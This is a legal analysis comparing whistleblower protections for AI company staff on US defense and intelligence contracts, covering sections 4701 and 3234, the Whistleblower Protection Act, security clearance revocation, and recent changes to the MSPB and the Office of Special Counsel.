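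OpenAI stated in March 2026 that defense intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services, and it has advertised for staff to work with such customers. If OpenAI signs one, an engineer on a military logistics project could lose the right to a jury trial over a report about the NSA. The engineer might not know about the agreement, because the government can classify a contract's existence.

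Anthropic's staff may have been in this position since 2024, when intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir. If that arrangement made Anthropic a subcontractor, section 4701 could have covered its employees for some reports but not for reports about intelligence work.

A company might have both an ordinary Army contract and an other transaction agreement with the NSA. If it argues that other transaction agreements aren't contracts, it has trouble also arguing that it is an NSA contractor, and the exclusion may not apply. Its Army engineers would then have more protection than if the NSA had used an ordinary contract.

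### The law that applies instead

A separate statute, 50 U.S.C. 3234, covers contractor employees in intelligence work. Congress extended it to them in 2018, and the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* gives the text as amended through December 2024. In some ways it protects more than section 4701. Employees can report a violation of any federal law, whether or not it relates to a contract, and since 2022 the mismanagement they report no longer has to be "gross". The statute also forbids threats and includes bad performance reviews and significant changes in duties among possible reprisals.

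The two laws differ most in who may receive the report:

| Recipient | Section 4701 | Section 3234 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's direct supervisor | Only if responsible for dealing with misconduct | Yes |
| Company's head of AI safety | Doubtful | Yes, if a supervisor responsible for the subject |
| Company's chief executive | Probably | Yes |
| Inspector General | Yes | Yes, if it is the appropriate one |
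| Member of a congressional intelligence committee | Yes | Yes |
| Any other member of Congress | Yes | Not listed |
| GAO or the Justice Department | Yes | Not listed |
| Director of National Intelligence | No | Yes |

The second row may be the most useful for AI staff, because a report about a model that deceives its users could easily fall within a head of safety's responsibilities. The disclosure must still be lawful, so the usual limits on sharing classified details apply.

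Unlike section 4701, section 3234 also states that a report doesn't lose protection because the employee made it orally, while off duty or in the normal course of their duties. A researcher who tests models for the NSA and tells a supervisor about a dangerous result could therefore be protected even though reporting results is the researcher's job.

The main list of recipients in section 3234 does not include members of Congress outside the intelligence committees. But another part of the section provides that nothing in it authorizes a personnel action against an employee who "lawfully discloses information to Congress". An employee who went to an armed services committee could argue that this sentence protects them, but they would not need that argument if they went to an intelligence committee instead.

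Enforcement is the statute's main weakness. The U.S. Code leaves enforcement to the President, who must follow the policies used for federal whistleblowers "to the fullest extent possible". The statute provides no right to sue, and therefore no jury, and sets no deadline for a decision. In practice, an agency's Inspector General reviews the complaint. An employee who is unhappy with the result can ask the intelligence community's Inspector General for an outside panel, which can recommend a remedy but can't order one. The statute also doesn't specify how the government would make a private company take back an engineer it had fired.

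Some employees may not be protected by either law. The exclusion in section 4701 covers the full list of intelligence organizations, including the intelligence branches of the armed forces. Section 3234 names only six: the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It also covers any other unit the President has determined to be mainly an intelligence organization, except the FBI. If an AI company's only intelligence customer is an Army intelligence unit without such a determination, its engineers may have no protection under either law for disclosing what they learn there.

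### One engineer under two laws

If an AI company has an ordinary contract with the Army for a logistics model and another contract with the NSA, an engineer there could move from one law's coverage to the other's within a few months.

In March, while working on the Army model, the engineer finds that the company has skipped a safety test that a federal regulation requires. Section 4701 covers a report of this to the Defense Department's Inspector General. If the company retaliates, the engineer can file a complaint and eventually take the case to a jury.

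In April the company lends the engineer to the NSA project, where someone has skipped the same test. Section 3234 covers the engineer's report of this and gives no right to sue. That section still covers the report after the engineer returns to the Army project in May, because the engineer discovered the skipped test while working for an intelligence agency.

In June an officer from the Defense Intelligence Agency visits the Army project and uses the logistics model to search Americans' travel records. The engineer sees this and reports it. Although the engineer was working for the Army, section 4701 doesn't apply, because the report relates to an intelligence agency's activity and the company is an NSA contractor. An engineer at a rival company with no intelligence customers could report the same search and keep the right to a jury.

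Few people could work out which law applies before deciding whether to speak. The simplest precaution is to choose a recipient who qualifies under both laws, such as the Inspector General of the agency that awarded the contract or a member of a congressional intelligence committee. That protects the report even if the engineer has misjudged which law applies, but it doesn't give the engineer a right to sue if only section 3234 applies.

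The contractor whistleblower bill now before Congress could remove most of this difference if the final version keeps the Senate's language on intelligence work. Without that language, the engineer in this example could not bring reports like those in April and June before a jury.

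## How contractor protections compare with those of federal employees

An Army civilian who saw that search of travel records could report it under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most civilian employees of the executive branch but not contractors' employees. The Act covers more kinds of wrongdoing than section 4701 does, and it protects reports to more kinds of people, including journalists in some cases. But it offers no jury trial, and since 2025 the President has taken much firmer control of the two offices that enforce it.

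### What federal employees can report

The main provision protecting federal employees is 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8) (full text on govinfo). It forbids managers to punish an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believes is evidence of violations of laws or regulations, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or serious danger to the public. These five subjects are nearly the same as those in section 4701.

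But except for reports of danger, section 4701 protects only disclosures related to the department's contracts, grants or funds. The Act has no such limit. If a base commander breaks a privacy rule unrelated to any contract, an Army civilian can report it under the Act, but an AI company's engineer on the same base may have no claim.

"Abuse of authority" also means something different in each law. For federal employees, it covers an arbitrary use of power that "adversely affects the rights of any person" or brings someone personal gain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). Under the contractor law, the conduct must be inconsistent with the department's mission or with a contract. If officers track Americans without good reason, their conduct easily fits the federal employees' definition, but a contractor's employee who reports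 it has to explain why it was inconsistent with either the mission or a contract.

Federal employees can also refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. Contractor employees will get that right only if the bill now before Congress becomes law. Federal employees can also report the censorship of research or technical information if the censorship would break the law or endanger people. This could help an Army data scientist whose superiors suppress a bad test result for a targeting model.

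An official who shows that the Army skipped a required test has made a protected disclosure, but the Act doesn't protect ordinary disagreements about policy, such as the view that the Army shouldn't use AI to choose targets at all.

Some decisions in federal employees' cases could also help contractor staff, since the laws share so much wording. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears those cases, has counted a danger to a specific group, even one inside the government, as a danger to the "public." An engineer who warns that a model puts soldiers at risk could cite those decisions in a claim under section 4701, though a district court wouldn't have to follow them.

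### When a federal employee can go to the press

Section 2302(b)(8)(A) lets a federal employee disclose wrongdoing to anyone, unless a law "specifically" prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for national defense or foreign affairs. The Supreme Court interpreted the first exception in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). The second covers classified information.

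Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal in Las Vegas. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its marshals on a possible plot to hijack passenger flights. A few days later the agency sent him a text message canceling all overnight missions from the city until early August. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels. MacLean called the Inspector General's office, where an agent told him there was "nothing that could be done". He then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and within 24 hours the agency put the marshals back on the flights.

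The TSA fired him in 2006 after learning that he was the source. The text message was not classified, but agency regulations prohibited disclosing details of air marshal deployments. The Supreme Court had to decide whether those regulations made the disclosure "specifically prohibited by law".

The Court held, by seven votes to two, that it did not. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that Congress had repeatedly written "law, rule, or regulation" in the same section but only "law" in this exception, so an agency's regulation didn't count. Otherwise an agency could escape the Act by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The government also relied on the statute that required the TSA to write secrecy regulations, but the Court found that the statute did not itself prohibit anything and left the agency to decide what to keep secret.

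The government warned that the ruling would let each of the TSA's 60,000 employees decide whether to disclose sensitive information. Roberts called the concern legitimate but said that Congress or the President would have to address it. The objection has some merit for military AI. A civilian tester might reveal an unclassified weakness in a model, believing that publicity will get it fixed, and an adversary might exploit it before that happens.

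The ruling matters for AI because agencies restrict much unclassified information by regulation or policy. Suppose a Pentagon civilian employee learns from test results that an unclassified AI system for approving medical leave is endangering patients. The Act would still protect the employee for giving the results to a newspaper, even if department policy prohibited their release. A statute protecting the AI company's trade secrets might remove that protection if it is specific enough. Section 4701 does not protect the company's engineer for giving the newspaper the same results, even if the engineer ran the tests.

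*MacLean* also shows how long such a case can take. The Court ruled almost nine years after the firing, and even then it only upheld a decision that sent the case back for more findings.

The First Amendment also gives federal employees some protection when they speak as citizens rather than as part of their official duties. Courts weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services. An AI company's employee can't invoke the First Amendment against the company, because it restrains only the government.

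### Classified reports

The Act has separate rules for information that can't be made public. A federal employee can take classified evidence to an Inspector General, the Special Counsel or an official chosen by the agency head. The exceptions for secrecy don't apply to these reports, so the Act protects them even though an executive order requires the information to stay secret. The employee must still use a secure channel and report to someone with a clearance.

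The rule for disclosures to Congress is narrower. Classified information qualifies only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources and methods. An Army civilian could probably give a committee classified results from a logistics model, but results that the NSA classified wouldn't qualify. The section states that nothing in it authorizes punishing an employee for disclosing information to Congress, but the executive branch has long claimed the power to control such disclosures, and courts have been reluctant to settle the dispute.

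Section 4701 lists every member of Congress as a recipient and doesn't distinguish by who classified the information. But it gives no right to disclose classified information beyond what other law already allows, so the contractor's apparent advantage here may matter little in practice.

Under a 1998 law, both intelligence employees and contractors can also bring an "urgent concern" to Congress through an Inspector General. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) defines this to include a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, and a false statement to Congress about such an activity. The law did not protect people who used this route. Congress added protection for agency employees in 2014 and for contractor employees in 2018.

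### The Special Counsel and the Board

A federal employee who suffers reprisal usually complains to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates mistreatment of federal staff. The office has 240 days to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe a reprisal occurred. If it finds them and the employee's agency won't fix the problem, the office can bring the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board on the employee's behalf. It can also ask the Board to pause a firing during the investigation. Section 4701 gives a contractor's employee no equivalent.

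The employee can go to the Board alone after 120 days without a result, or as soon as the office closes the case. Someone the agency has fired can generally appeal straight to the Board and raise the reprisal as a defense. One federal court has called the system a "procedural obstacle course".

An administrative judge hears the evidence, and either side can ask the Board's members to review the decision. Section 4701 adopts the same burden of proof. The Board can order reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages and legal costs, and the losing side can appeal to a federal appeals court. These procedures and remedies don't apply to the loss of a security clearance, because courts don't treat that loss as a "personnel action" under the Act.

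The Special Counsel also receives reports of the wrongdoing itself. The office has 45 days to decide whether a federal employee's report is substantially likely to show wrongdoing. If so, it must send the report to the agency head, who must investigate and respond in writing, normally within 60 days. The response goes to the President and to the congressional committees that oversee the agency. The office may forward an outsider's report, but it can't require the agency to investigate. An AI company's employee who writes to the Special Counsel also risks going unprotected, since section 4701 doesn't name the office as a recipient.

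### Four kinds of employee

The Defense Department civilian in this table works outside the intelligence agencies, and the defense contractor's agreement is an ordinary contract.

| Employee | Protected subjects | Recipients | Press | Investigator | Forum | Jury trial | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department civilian | Any violation of law, rule or regulation; gross mismanagement; gross waste; abuse of authority; danger to the public | Anyone, if the information is unclassified and no statute bars disclosure; separate lists for classified reports | Yes, on the same condition | Office of Special Counsel | Merit Systems Protection Board, then an appeals court | No | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal costs |
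| AI company employee on a defense contract | Similar, but all except danger must relate to the department's contracts, grants or funds | Seven kinds, including any member of Congress | No | Defense Department Inspector General | Agency head, then a federal district court | Yes | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal costs |
| AI company employee on intelligence work | Any violation of federal law, rule or regulation; mismanagement; gross waste; abuse of authority; danger to the public | Supervisors, company head, agency head, Inspectors General, Director of National Intelligence, intelligence committees | No | Agency's Inspector General | Internal agency process, with possible review by an outside panel | No | Whatever the agency orders; the panel can only recommend |
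| Intelligence agency employee | Same as for the intelligence contractor | Much the same, without the company officials | No | Agency's Inspector General | Same internal process | No | Same |

A civilian employee's protection depends on the office as well as the department. The Act excludes the FBI and the six main intelligence agencies, and the President can exclude other units that mainly do foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A federal appeals court held in 2004, in a case about a civilian in a Navy special projects office, that only the President or a lawful delegate can make that decision. A civilian in an Army intelligence unit that the President has not excluded therefore keeps the full protection of the Act, while an AI engineer employed by a contractor in the same unit may have no protection because neither of the two contractor laws applies.

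### The same warning under each law

Suppose a model translates messages from civilians in a war zone and sometimes drops the word "not". "The fighters have not come back to the school" becomes "The fighters have come back to the school." A department regulation requires a linguist to check each translation before anyone uses it to plan a strike, but a manager has waived the check to save time.

One AI company supplies the model to the Army, and another supplies it to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). An Army civilian, a DIA analyst and an engineer at each company all discover the problem. Each tells a direct supervisor and then takes classified examples to the appropriate Inspector General through a secure channel. After an official confirms that the fault and the waived check are unclassified, each of the four describes them to a newspaper and then loses their job.

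The Army civilian's report to the supervisor is protected even if the supervisor waived the check, and even if the report was only made in conversation. The newspaper interview is protected because the information is unclassified, unless a statute specifically forbids its release. The civilian can appeal the firing directly to the Board, or ask the Special Counsel to seek a halt to it.

The report that the engineer at the Army's supplier made to the supervisor is protected only if the supervisor is responsible for dealing with misconduct. The report to the Inspector General is much safer. The company might argue that the Army's waiver had nothing to do with the contract, but the engineer can rely on the danger to people near the school. The interview is not protected, and it weakens the rest of the case because the company can say that it fires anyone who talks to the press about a customer.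 If the company proves this by clear and convincing evidence, it wins. Without the interview, the engineer would have a strong claim and could put it to a jury after 210 days.

50 U.S.C. 3234 protects the engineer at the DIA's supplier for telling the supervisor or the Inspector General, but again not for giving the interview. This engineer can't go to court and must depend on an intelligence agency to order the private company to provide a remedy.

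The DIA analyst has almost the same rights but is less protected in one situation. Under a note to section 3234 in the U.S. Code, an intelligence employee loses the section's protection if the agency dismisses them under certain national security powers and the agency head tells the congressional intelligence committees within 30 days. Those powers apply to government jobs, so the DIA can't use them to fire the company's engineer.

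The Army civilian has by far the most freedom to choose whom to tell. But if both are fired, I don't think the civilian is clearly better off than an engineer who told only the Inspector General. The civilian can get a hearing sooner, and an agency may take up the case, but the engineer can bring the case before a jury and a judge with life tenure, none of whom works for the President.

### Changes to the Board and the Special Counsel

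That difference matters more than it did two years ago. In 2025 President Trump fired Cathy Harris, a Democratic member of the Board, and Hampton Dellinger, the Special Counsel. From that spring until October, the Board had too few members to decide appeals. Its administrative judges kept working, but employees and agencies that wanted the members to review a ruling had to wait.

The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) regained its quorum when the Senate confirmed James Woodruff (FEDmanager, *MSPB Quorum Restored after Confirmation of James Woodruff*). He became chairman on 7 August 2026 (MSPB, *James J. Woodruff II Confirmed as Chairman*, 2026). Woodruff and the only other member, Henry Kerner, are Republicans. The third seat is vacant, and no party may hold more than two seats (FEDmanager, *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*).

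The Office of Special Counsel had no permanent head for well over a year. Jamieson Greer ran it as acting Special Counsel. In August, the Senate confirmed Charles Baldis, who had been Greer's senior counsel there, as Special Counsel (Office of Special Counsel, *Senate Confirms Charles Baldis as Special Counsel of OSC*, 2026).

Filling these posts restored the offices' ability to act but not their independence. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the President can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The next day, the Court declined to hear Harris's case, leaving in place a decision that upheld her firing, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

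The government argues that the Constitution gives executive power to an elected President, who must be able to remove the people who use it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision "reshapes our government". The practical objection for whistleblowers is that Board members judge disputes between employees and agencies that the President runs, and the President can now fire a member for ruling against an agency. This gives employees less reason to trust the Board in politically awkward cases, though it doesn't show that members have ruled unfairly.

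Other changes could reduce the number of cases that reach the Board. At the end of July, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) finalized four rules that move several kinds of appeal from the Board to itself (Wagner (2026), in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*). OPM says its own review is quicker and cheaper. Critics object that OPM would be judging whether other agencies had followed personnel rules that it wrote. Congress gave whistleblowers the right to go to the Board after complaining to the Special Counsel, and a regulation can't repeal that right. But the new rules could make this the main route for employees who say they were laid off in reprisal.

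The government has also fired some employees by relying directly on the President's powers under Article II of the Constitution instead of the usual civil service procedures. The full Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals from the Board, agreed in June to consider a challenge to these firings (Wagner (2026), in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). The Justice Department fired Liz Oyer as pardon attorney after she refused to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's gun rights. She has sued for reinstatement, calling the Board "a dead end" (Wagner (2026), in *Former pardon atty calls MSPB ‘a dead end,’ sues for reinstatement*).

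None of this changes an AI company employee's claim under section 4701, which never goes to the Board or the Special Counsel. However, contractor employees who apply for government jobs can bring a different claim before the Board. In 2022 the Board agreed to hear a contractor employee's claim that the Army had refused to hire him because of his whistleblowing. An AI researcher who reports a problem at a contractor and then applies for a civilian job at the Pentagon could bring the same kind of claim, which would go to the Board as a federal employee's would.

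### Policy employees

In February 2026 OPM finalized a rule creating a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career employees whose work influences policy. OPM expected it to cover about 50,000 positions. Employees in these positions can't use the usual procedures to contest a dismissal. The administration argues that a President needs to be able to remove officials who perform badly or obstruct the policies that voters chose. Unions and other critics say the rule lets political appointees replace experts with loyalists and will discourage honest advice.

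The rule also affects whistleblowers, because the Act excludes posts exempt from competitive hiring due to their "policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". An employee in such a post has to rely on the agency's own rules against reprisal instead of the Special Counsel and the Board. The official who drafts the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons could easily fall into this category, while a technician who tests the weapons' software probably wouldn't.

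Under the Act, the exclusion applies if the post had that status before the personnel action, even if it gained that status after the disclosure. An agency could therefore move an employee's post into the category after the employee reports a problem, then fire the employee. The employee could argue that the move was itself a reprisal.

The category applies only to government jobs, so an AI company's employees can't be placed in it. Section 3234 likewise excludes policy posts at intelligence agencies but has no such exclusion for contractor employees. The rule might still affect contractor employees indirectly, because a Pentagon official who can be fired more easily may be less willing to act on an engineer's warning.

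### Inspector General complaints at the Defense Department

Changes to the Inspector General system affect contractor employees more directly than federal employees, because contractor employees cannot turn to the Special Counsel. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's Inspector General and more than a dozen others, citing changing priorities. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice, but did not reinstate them.

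On 30 September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of how the department handles complaints, promising "no more frivolous complaints, no more anonymous complaints". He wanted inspectors to dismiss weak allegations sooner and track repeat complainants more closely. He said unproven complaints could stall an officer's career for months or years. That is a real problem, and a faster process would also help honest complainants. Critics replied that people who fear reprisal often won't report anything unless they can do it anonymously, and that repeat complainants may be describing a problem nobody has fixed.

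Section 4701 requires the Inspector General to investigate contractor employees' reprisal complaints, and a department policy can't override that duty. The ban on anonymity makes little difference to these complaints, because an employee who wants their job back has to give their name anyway.

The policy could matter more for the original warning, because an engineer who would have sent an anonymous tip about the translation model may now have to choose between identifying themselves and keeping quiet. The contractor statute's text on govinfo defines "Inspector General" to include any inspector general who oversees contracts awarded for the Secretary of Defense, so the engineer may have more than one office to choose from. A named report also makes a later reprisal claim easier to prove, if the engineer can show that the manager who fired them knew about the report.

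## How a clearance can be lost and what courts will review

A manager who wants that engineer gone may not need to fire the engineer for speaking. If the job requires a clearance and the government revokes it, the company can let the engineer go for being unable to do the work. Section 4701 may apply to the company's actions, but courts almost never review the government's decision to revoke a clearance, and a jury can't restore it.

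### What the company can do alone

Only the government can suspend or revoke a clearance. But the company has much control over whether an employee can use one, because a clearance is only useful to someone whose employer has classified work for them.

| Step | Who can take it | Effect | Clearance hearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the employee off a classified project | Company or government customer | Access ends, but eligibility remains | No |
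| Ending the employee's job or sponsorship | Company | Eligibility becomes inactive; another cleared company can often revive it within two years | No |
| Reporting adverse information | Company | The government decides whether to act | Only if the government then moves to revoke |
| Suspending the clearance | Government | Access stops during an investigation | Not beforehand |
| Revoking the clearance | Government | Eligibility ends | Usually |

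An employee who loses a project this way gets no hearing, because they are still formally eligible. But the company has made an employment decision, and section 4701 can cover that even if the employee's pay stays the same.

The Tenth Circuit reached that result in *Casias v. Raytheon Company* (2022). Bruce Casias ran independent testing of Raytheon's GPS project for the Air Force, which was more than a billion dollars over budget. In November 2015 his superior told him to mark incomplete tasks as complete. Casias did so, sent the data to the Air Force and immediately told Raytheon's leaders about the instruction. In May 2016 the company moved him from a job managing dozens of people to one managing two, with the same title, salary and benefits.

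Raytheon argued that it had reassigned Casias, not demoted him. It also argued that the superior had moved him for obeying the order to falsify data, a reason the statute doesn't forbid. The jury rejected both arguments and awarded him $1 million for distress and other noneconomic harm, plus $43,000 in back pay. The trial judge struck the back pay because the move hadn't cost Casias any wages. The appeals court upheld the $1 million in a decision that isn't binding precedent. In its view, a loss of responsibilities can be a reprisal when it also damages someone's reputation and job prospects, but it isn't enough alone.

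An AI company could likewise move a researcher from a classified targeting model to a consumer product at the same salary. The researcher might find it harder to show damage than Casias did, because unclassified work at a leading AI company is often just as prestigious. Casias could point to the lower rank and pay of his next job.

A company can also remove an engineer it doesn't employ from a project. Judge Randolph Moss of the federal district court in Washington considered this in December 2025 in *Angeline v. ATCS, PLLC* (FindLaw), a case under section 4712, the statute for civilian contracts. Barry Angeline was training staff of the disaster agency FEMA in Puerto Rico. ATCS held the contract, and Angeline worked for a subcontractor two levels below it. He complained to congressional offices about mismanagement and told an Inspector General that a FEMA employee had asked for the answers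 to the final exam. Shortly afterwards, an ATCS manager told him he was off the project.

Angeline argued that any contractor's employee can sue any contractor that retaliates. Judge Moss rejected that reading because it had no clear limit, and because firing, demotion and reinstatement are things an employer does. But he also refused to rule for ATCS. The statute might still cover a prime contractor that does something equivalent to firing, such as removing a subcontractor's employee from the list of approved staff. He pointed out that section 4701, like section 4712, doesn't specify who has to commit the reprisal. The parties hadn't established whether ATCS removed Angeline or only passed on FEMA's decision, and if FEMA alone removed him, ATCS did not violate the statute.

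If Palantir removed an AI company's engineer from a shared Pentagon project, the engineer might have a claim against Palantir, but no court has settled the question. The Defense Department's Inspector General has read the defense statute broadly at least once. According to Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, the Inspector General found in 2018 that the contractor Leidos had broken the law by leaving a subcontractor out of a follow-on contract after she complained of a hostile workplace.

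### Adverse information reports

Part 117 requires a company to send DCSA adverse information about its cleared employees. The company may not rely on "rumor or innuendo", but it doesn't have to prove an allegation or let the employee answer it before reporting. The duty continues after the employee leaves, so a company can fire someone and then report them. If the employee works at a government site, the company also gives a copy of the report to the security contact there. If an engineer posted to a military command has complained about an office there, that office could receive the report.

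Suppose an engineer tells the Inspector General about false billing, and a week later the engineer's manager tells the security officer that the engineer took classified notes home. If the accusation is true, the company must report it, whatever the manager's motive. If the manager made it up, DCSA may take months to find out, and the engineer may have no access in the meantime.

The engineer probably can't sue the company for defamation. The regulation, as eCFR reproduces it, cites *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 Fourth Circuit decision, for the rule that a company may not be liable for statements that the regulation or a contract requires it to make to the government. The court treated this protection as absolute, so proof of malice doesn't defeat it. The argument for the rule is that companies would otherwise withhold real warnings for fear of lawsuits. The engineer could reply that no regulation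 "requires" a report the company knows to be false. That reading of the words is reasonable, but it would let a court examine the motive behind any report, which the rule exists to prevent.

The rule is about defamation, so it doesn't settle whether a company that files a false report to punish a whistleblower has "otherwise discriminated against" them under section 4701.

### *Greene* and the right to a hearing

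Contractor employees get hearings largely because of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who was vice president and general manager of ERCO, a Maryland company that made flight simulators and rocket launchers for the Navy. The Supreme Court described how he lost his career in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959).

In 1951 a military board revoked Greene's clearances because he had associated with Communists and visited the Russian embassy. Greene explained that the Communists were friends of his former wife and that he went to embassies to sell ERCO's products. A review board believed him and cleared him for secret work in January 1952. Fifteen months later the Secretary of the Navy reversed that decision without a hearing and asked ERCO to keep him away from its Navy projects. ERCO "had no choice but to comply", the Court wrote, and Greene lost his job. The company's chairman later swore that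 this was the only reason he lost it. Greene couldn't find work as an aeronautical engineer anywhere else.

He did get a hearing in 1954, but the board relied on confidential statements from people he could neither identify nor question. The board's members hadn't met these people either and worked from investigators' summaries. The Supreme Court held that neither the President nor Congress had authorized the Defense Department to take away someone's livelihood in this way. It did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a procedure if either authorized it.

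President Eisenhower responded within eight months with *Executive Order 10865* (Office of the Federal Register, 1960). It gives contractor employees written reasons, a chance to reply, a personal appearance, and the right to have a lawyer and to cross-examine people who made statements against them. The right to cross-examine has exceptions for confidential intelligence informants and for some witnesses who can't appear. If the government relies on one of these exceptions, the employee gets a summary of the evidence, and only the head of the department can make the final decision against them.

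Section 9 of the order allows a department head to skip all of these procedures if they "cannot be invoked consistently with the national security". Only the department head can make that decision, and it is conclusive under the order.

### From suspension to appeal

For most contractor employees the hearing now takes place at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which is separate from DCSA. DOHA handles cases for contractors of the Defense Department and more than 30 other agencies. A case goes like this:

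1. DCSA learns of a concern and may suspend the clearance while it investigates.
2. If the concern remains, the government sends a statement of reasons. It applies 13 guidelines, on matters such as debt, foreign influence, personal conduct and the handling of protected information.
3. The employee answers each allegation under oath, normally within 20 days, and can ask for a hearing.
4. An administrative judge hears the evidence and makes a finding on each allegation.
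5. The losing side has 15 days from the date of the decision to file an appeal and 45 days from that date to file a brief.
6. The Appeal Board reviews the record of the hearing.

An employee who suspects a reprisal has several disadvantages here. *DOHA Hearings*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers, explains that the judge cannot compel witnesses. A colleague who heard the manager threaten the engineer can therefore decline to appear, and the Appeal Board won't accept new evidence if that colleague later agrees to testify. The judge also has to decide whether the employee is a security risk, and doubts count against the employee. If the engineer did take notes home, that still matters even if the manager wanted revenge.

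The company can also stop a case before the hearing. Under eCFR's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Program*, cases generally end when the employee no longer needs access, unless a hearing has begun, the government has issued a decision, or it has suspended the clearance and the employee asks in writing to continue. An engineer whose company fires them soon after reporting them may therefore never get to answer the report. The next cleared employer may see an unresolved problem in the government's database and hire someone else. If DCSA has suspended the clearance, the engineer should make that written request at once.

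Hearings in SCI cases have moved from DCSA to DOHA. Under a 2025 arrangement, DCSA offered contractor employees a hearing before one of its own adjudicators (ClearanceJobs, *New DCSA Due Process and Appeals Procedure*, 2025). A Pentagon legal opinion then ended these hearings because DCSA also conducts the investigations, and sent the cases to DOHA (ClearanceJobs, *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program*, 2026). The law firm JAG Defense notes that DOHA will also review cases DCSA has already decided. Employees who lost may get a remedy if they were denied due process, while those who won may face a new hearing if legal errors could have compromised national security.

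Special access programs offer fewer procedural protections than ordinary clearances. In January 2026 the Air Force ended hearings in appeals over access to its programs, and the director of the central program office now makes the final decision, according to Federal News Network (2026). A lawyer it interviewed couldn't tell from the Air Force memo whether people may still reply in writing. An AI researcher could keep a Top Secret clearance but lose access, without a hearing, to the Air Force program they were hired for.

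### *Egan*

Nearly thirty years after *Greene*, the Supreme Court decided in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) how far anyone outside the responsible agency could question a clearance decision. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a base in Washington State that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two earlier convictions he hadn't disclosed, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy fired him.

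Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Its hearing official ruled that the Navy had to justify the denial, and a federal appeals court later agreed that the Board could review it. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance, and that a clearance decision is a prediction about how someone may behave, which an "outside nonexpert body" can't reasonably second-guess. He also found the Board's standard of proof in conflict with the clearance standard. Officials may grant a clearance only when doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, so they should err on the side of denial, whereas the Board would have made the government prove that denial was more likely than not justified.

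Egan pointed out that, oddly, a harsher law for summary dismissals on security grounds would have given him a hearing before his agency. The Court answered that he had received notice, a chance to respond and an internal appeal, all while on full pay.

According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Board can still check whether the job required a clearance, whether the agency denied one, whether it followed the required procedures, and whether it could have moved the employee to a nonsensitive job. Blackmun wrote that courts traditionally stay out of national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

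### Claims that a revocation was retaliation

Egan was a federal employee who didn't claim that the Navy had punished him for speaking, but later courts applied the decision to people who did make such claims. The Federal Circuit held in *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000) that the Board can't review a clearance suspension even if the employee calls it a reprisal for whistleblowing. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), an intelligence officer said the government had revoked his clearance because of his race, national origin and protected speech. FEDweek reports that the court held *Egan* barred his claims under both the Constitution and civil rights law.

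People still sue over clearance decisions. In August 2026, Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, said he would sue the Trump administration to restore his clearance (Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his security clearance* (2026)).

Courts disagree more about claims based on a false report. The Fourth Circuit took the stricter view in *Becerra v. Dalton* (1996), holding that *Egan* bars challenges to the start of a security investigation as well as to its result. That leaves little room for a claim about the report that prompted the investigation.

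The D.C. Circuit allowed a narrow type of claim in *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012). Wilfred Rattigan, an FBI official at the American embassy in Saudi Arabia, had complained of discrimination. Colleagues then reported him as a possible security risk, and the FBI investigated and found no basis for the concerns. A jury awarded him $300,000. The appeals court threw out the verdict but held that he could pursue his claim if he proved that a colleague had retaliated by knowingly reporting false information. The court reasoned that the government needs its staff to report honest doubts, even weak ones, but has no such need for reports they know are false. In 2015 the same court ruled against Rattigan because he couldn't show that anyone had known the report was false.

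This compromise seems sensible, but few employees will be able to use it. Most damaging reports contain something true, and a manager who exaggerates isn't necessarily lying. An employee would need something like an email in which the manager admits inventing the story.

Contractor employees can also sue the company instead of the government. Hossein Zeinali, an engineer of Iranian descent, lost his job at Raytheon after the government denied him a clearance. The Ninth Circuit held in 2011 that *Egan* didn't stop him from suing Raytheon for discrimination, as long as the court didn't have to judge the denial. He could try to prove that Raytheon had kept other engineers who lacked clearances, but he lost because his evidence didn't show that.

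This argument may suit AI companies' employees better than it suited Greene or Egan, whose employers had no other work for them. A large AI company has hundreds of jobs that require no clearance. If it normally finds such a job for a researcher who loses a clearance over an unpaid debt, but fires one who loses a clearance after going to the Inspector General, a jury can compare how the company treated them without asking whether DCSA was right.

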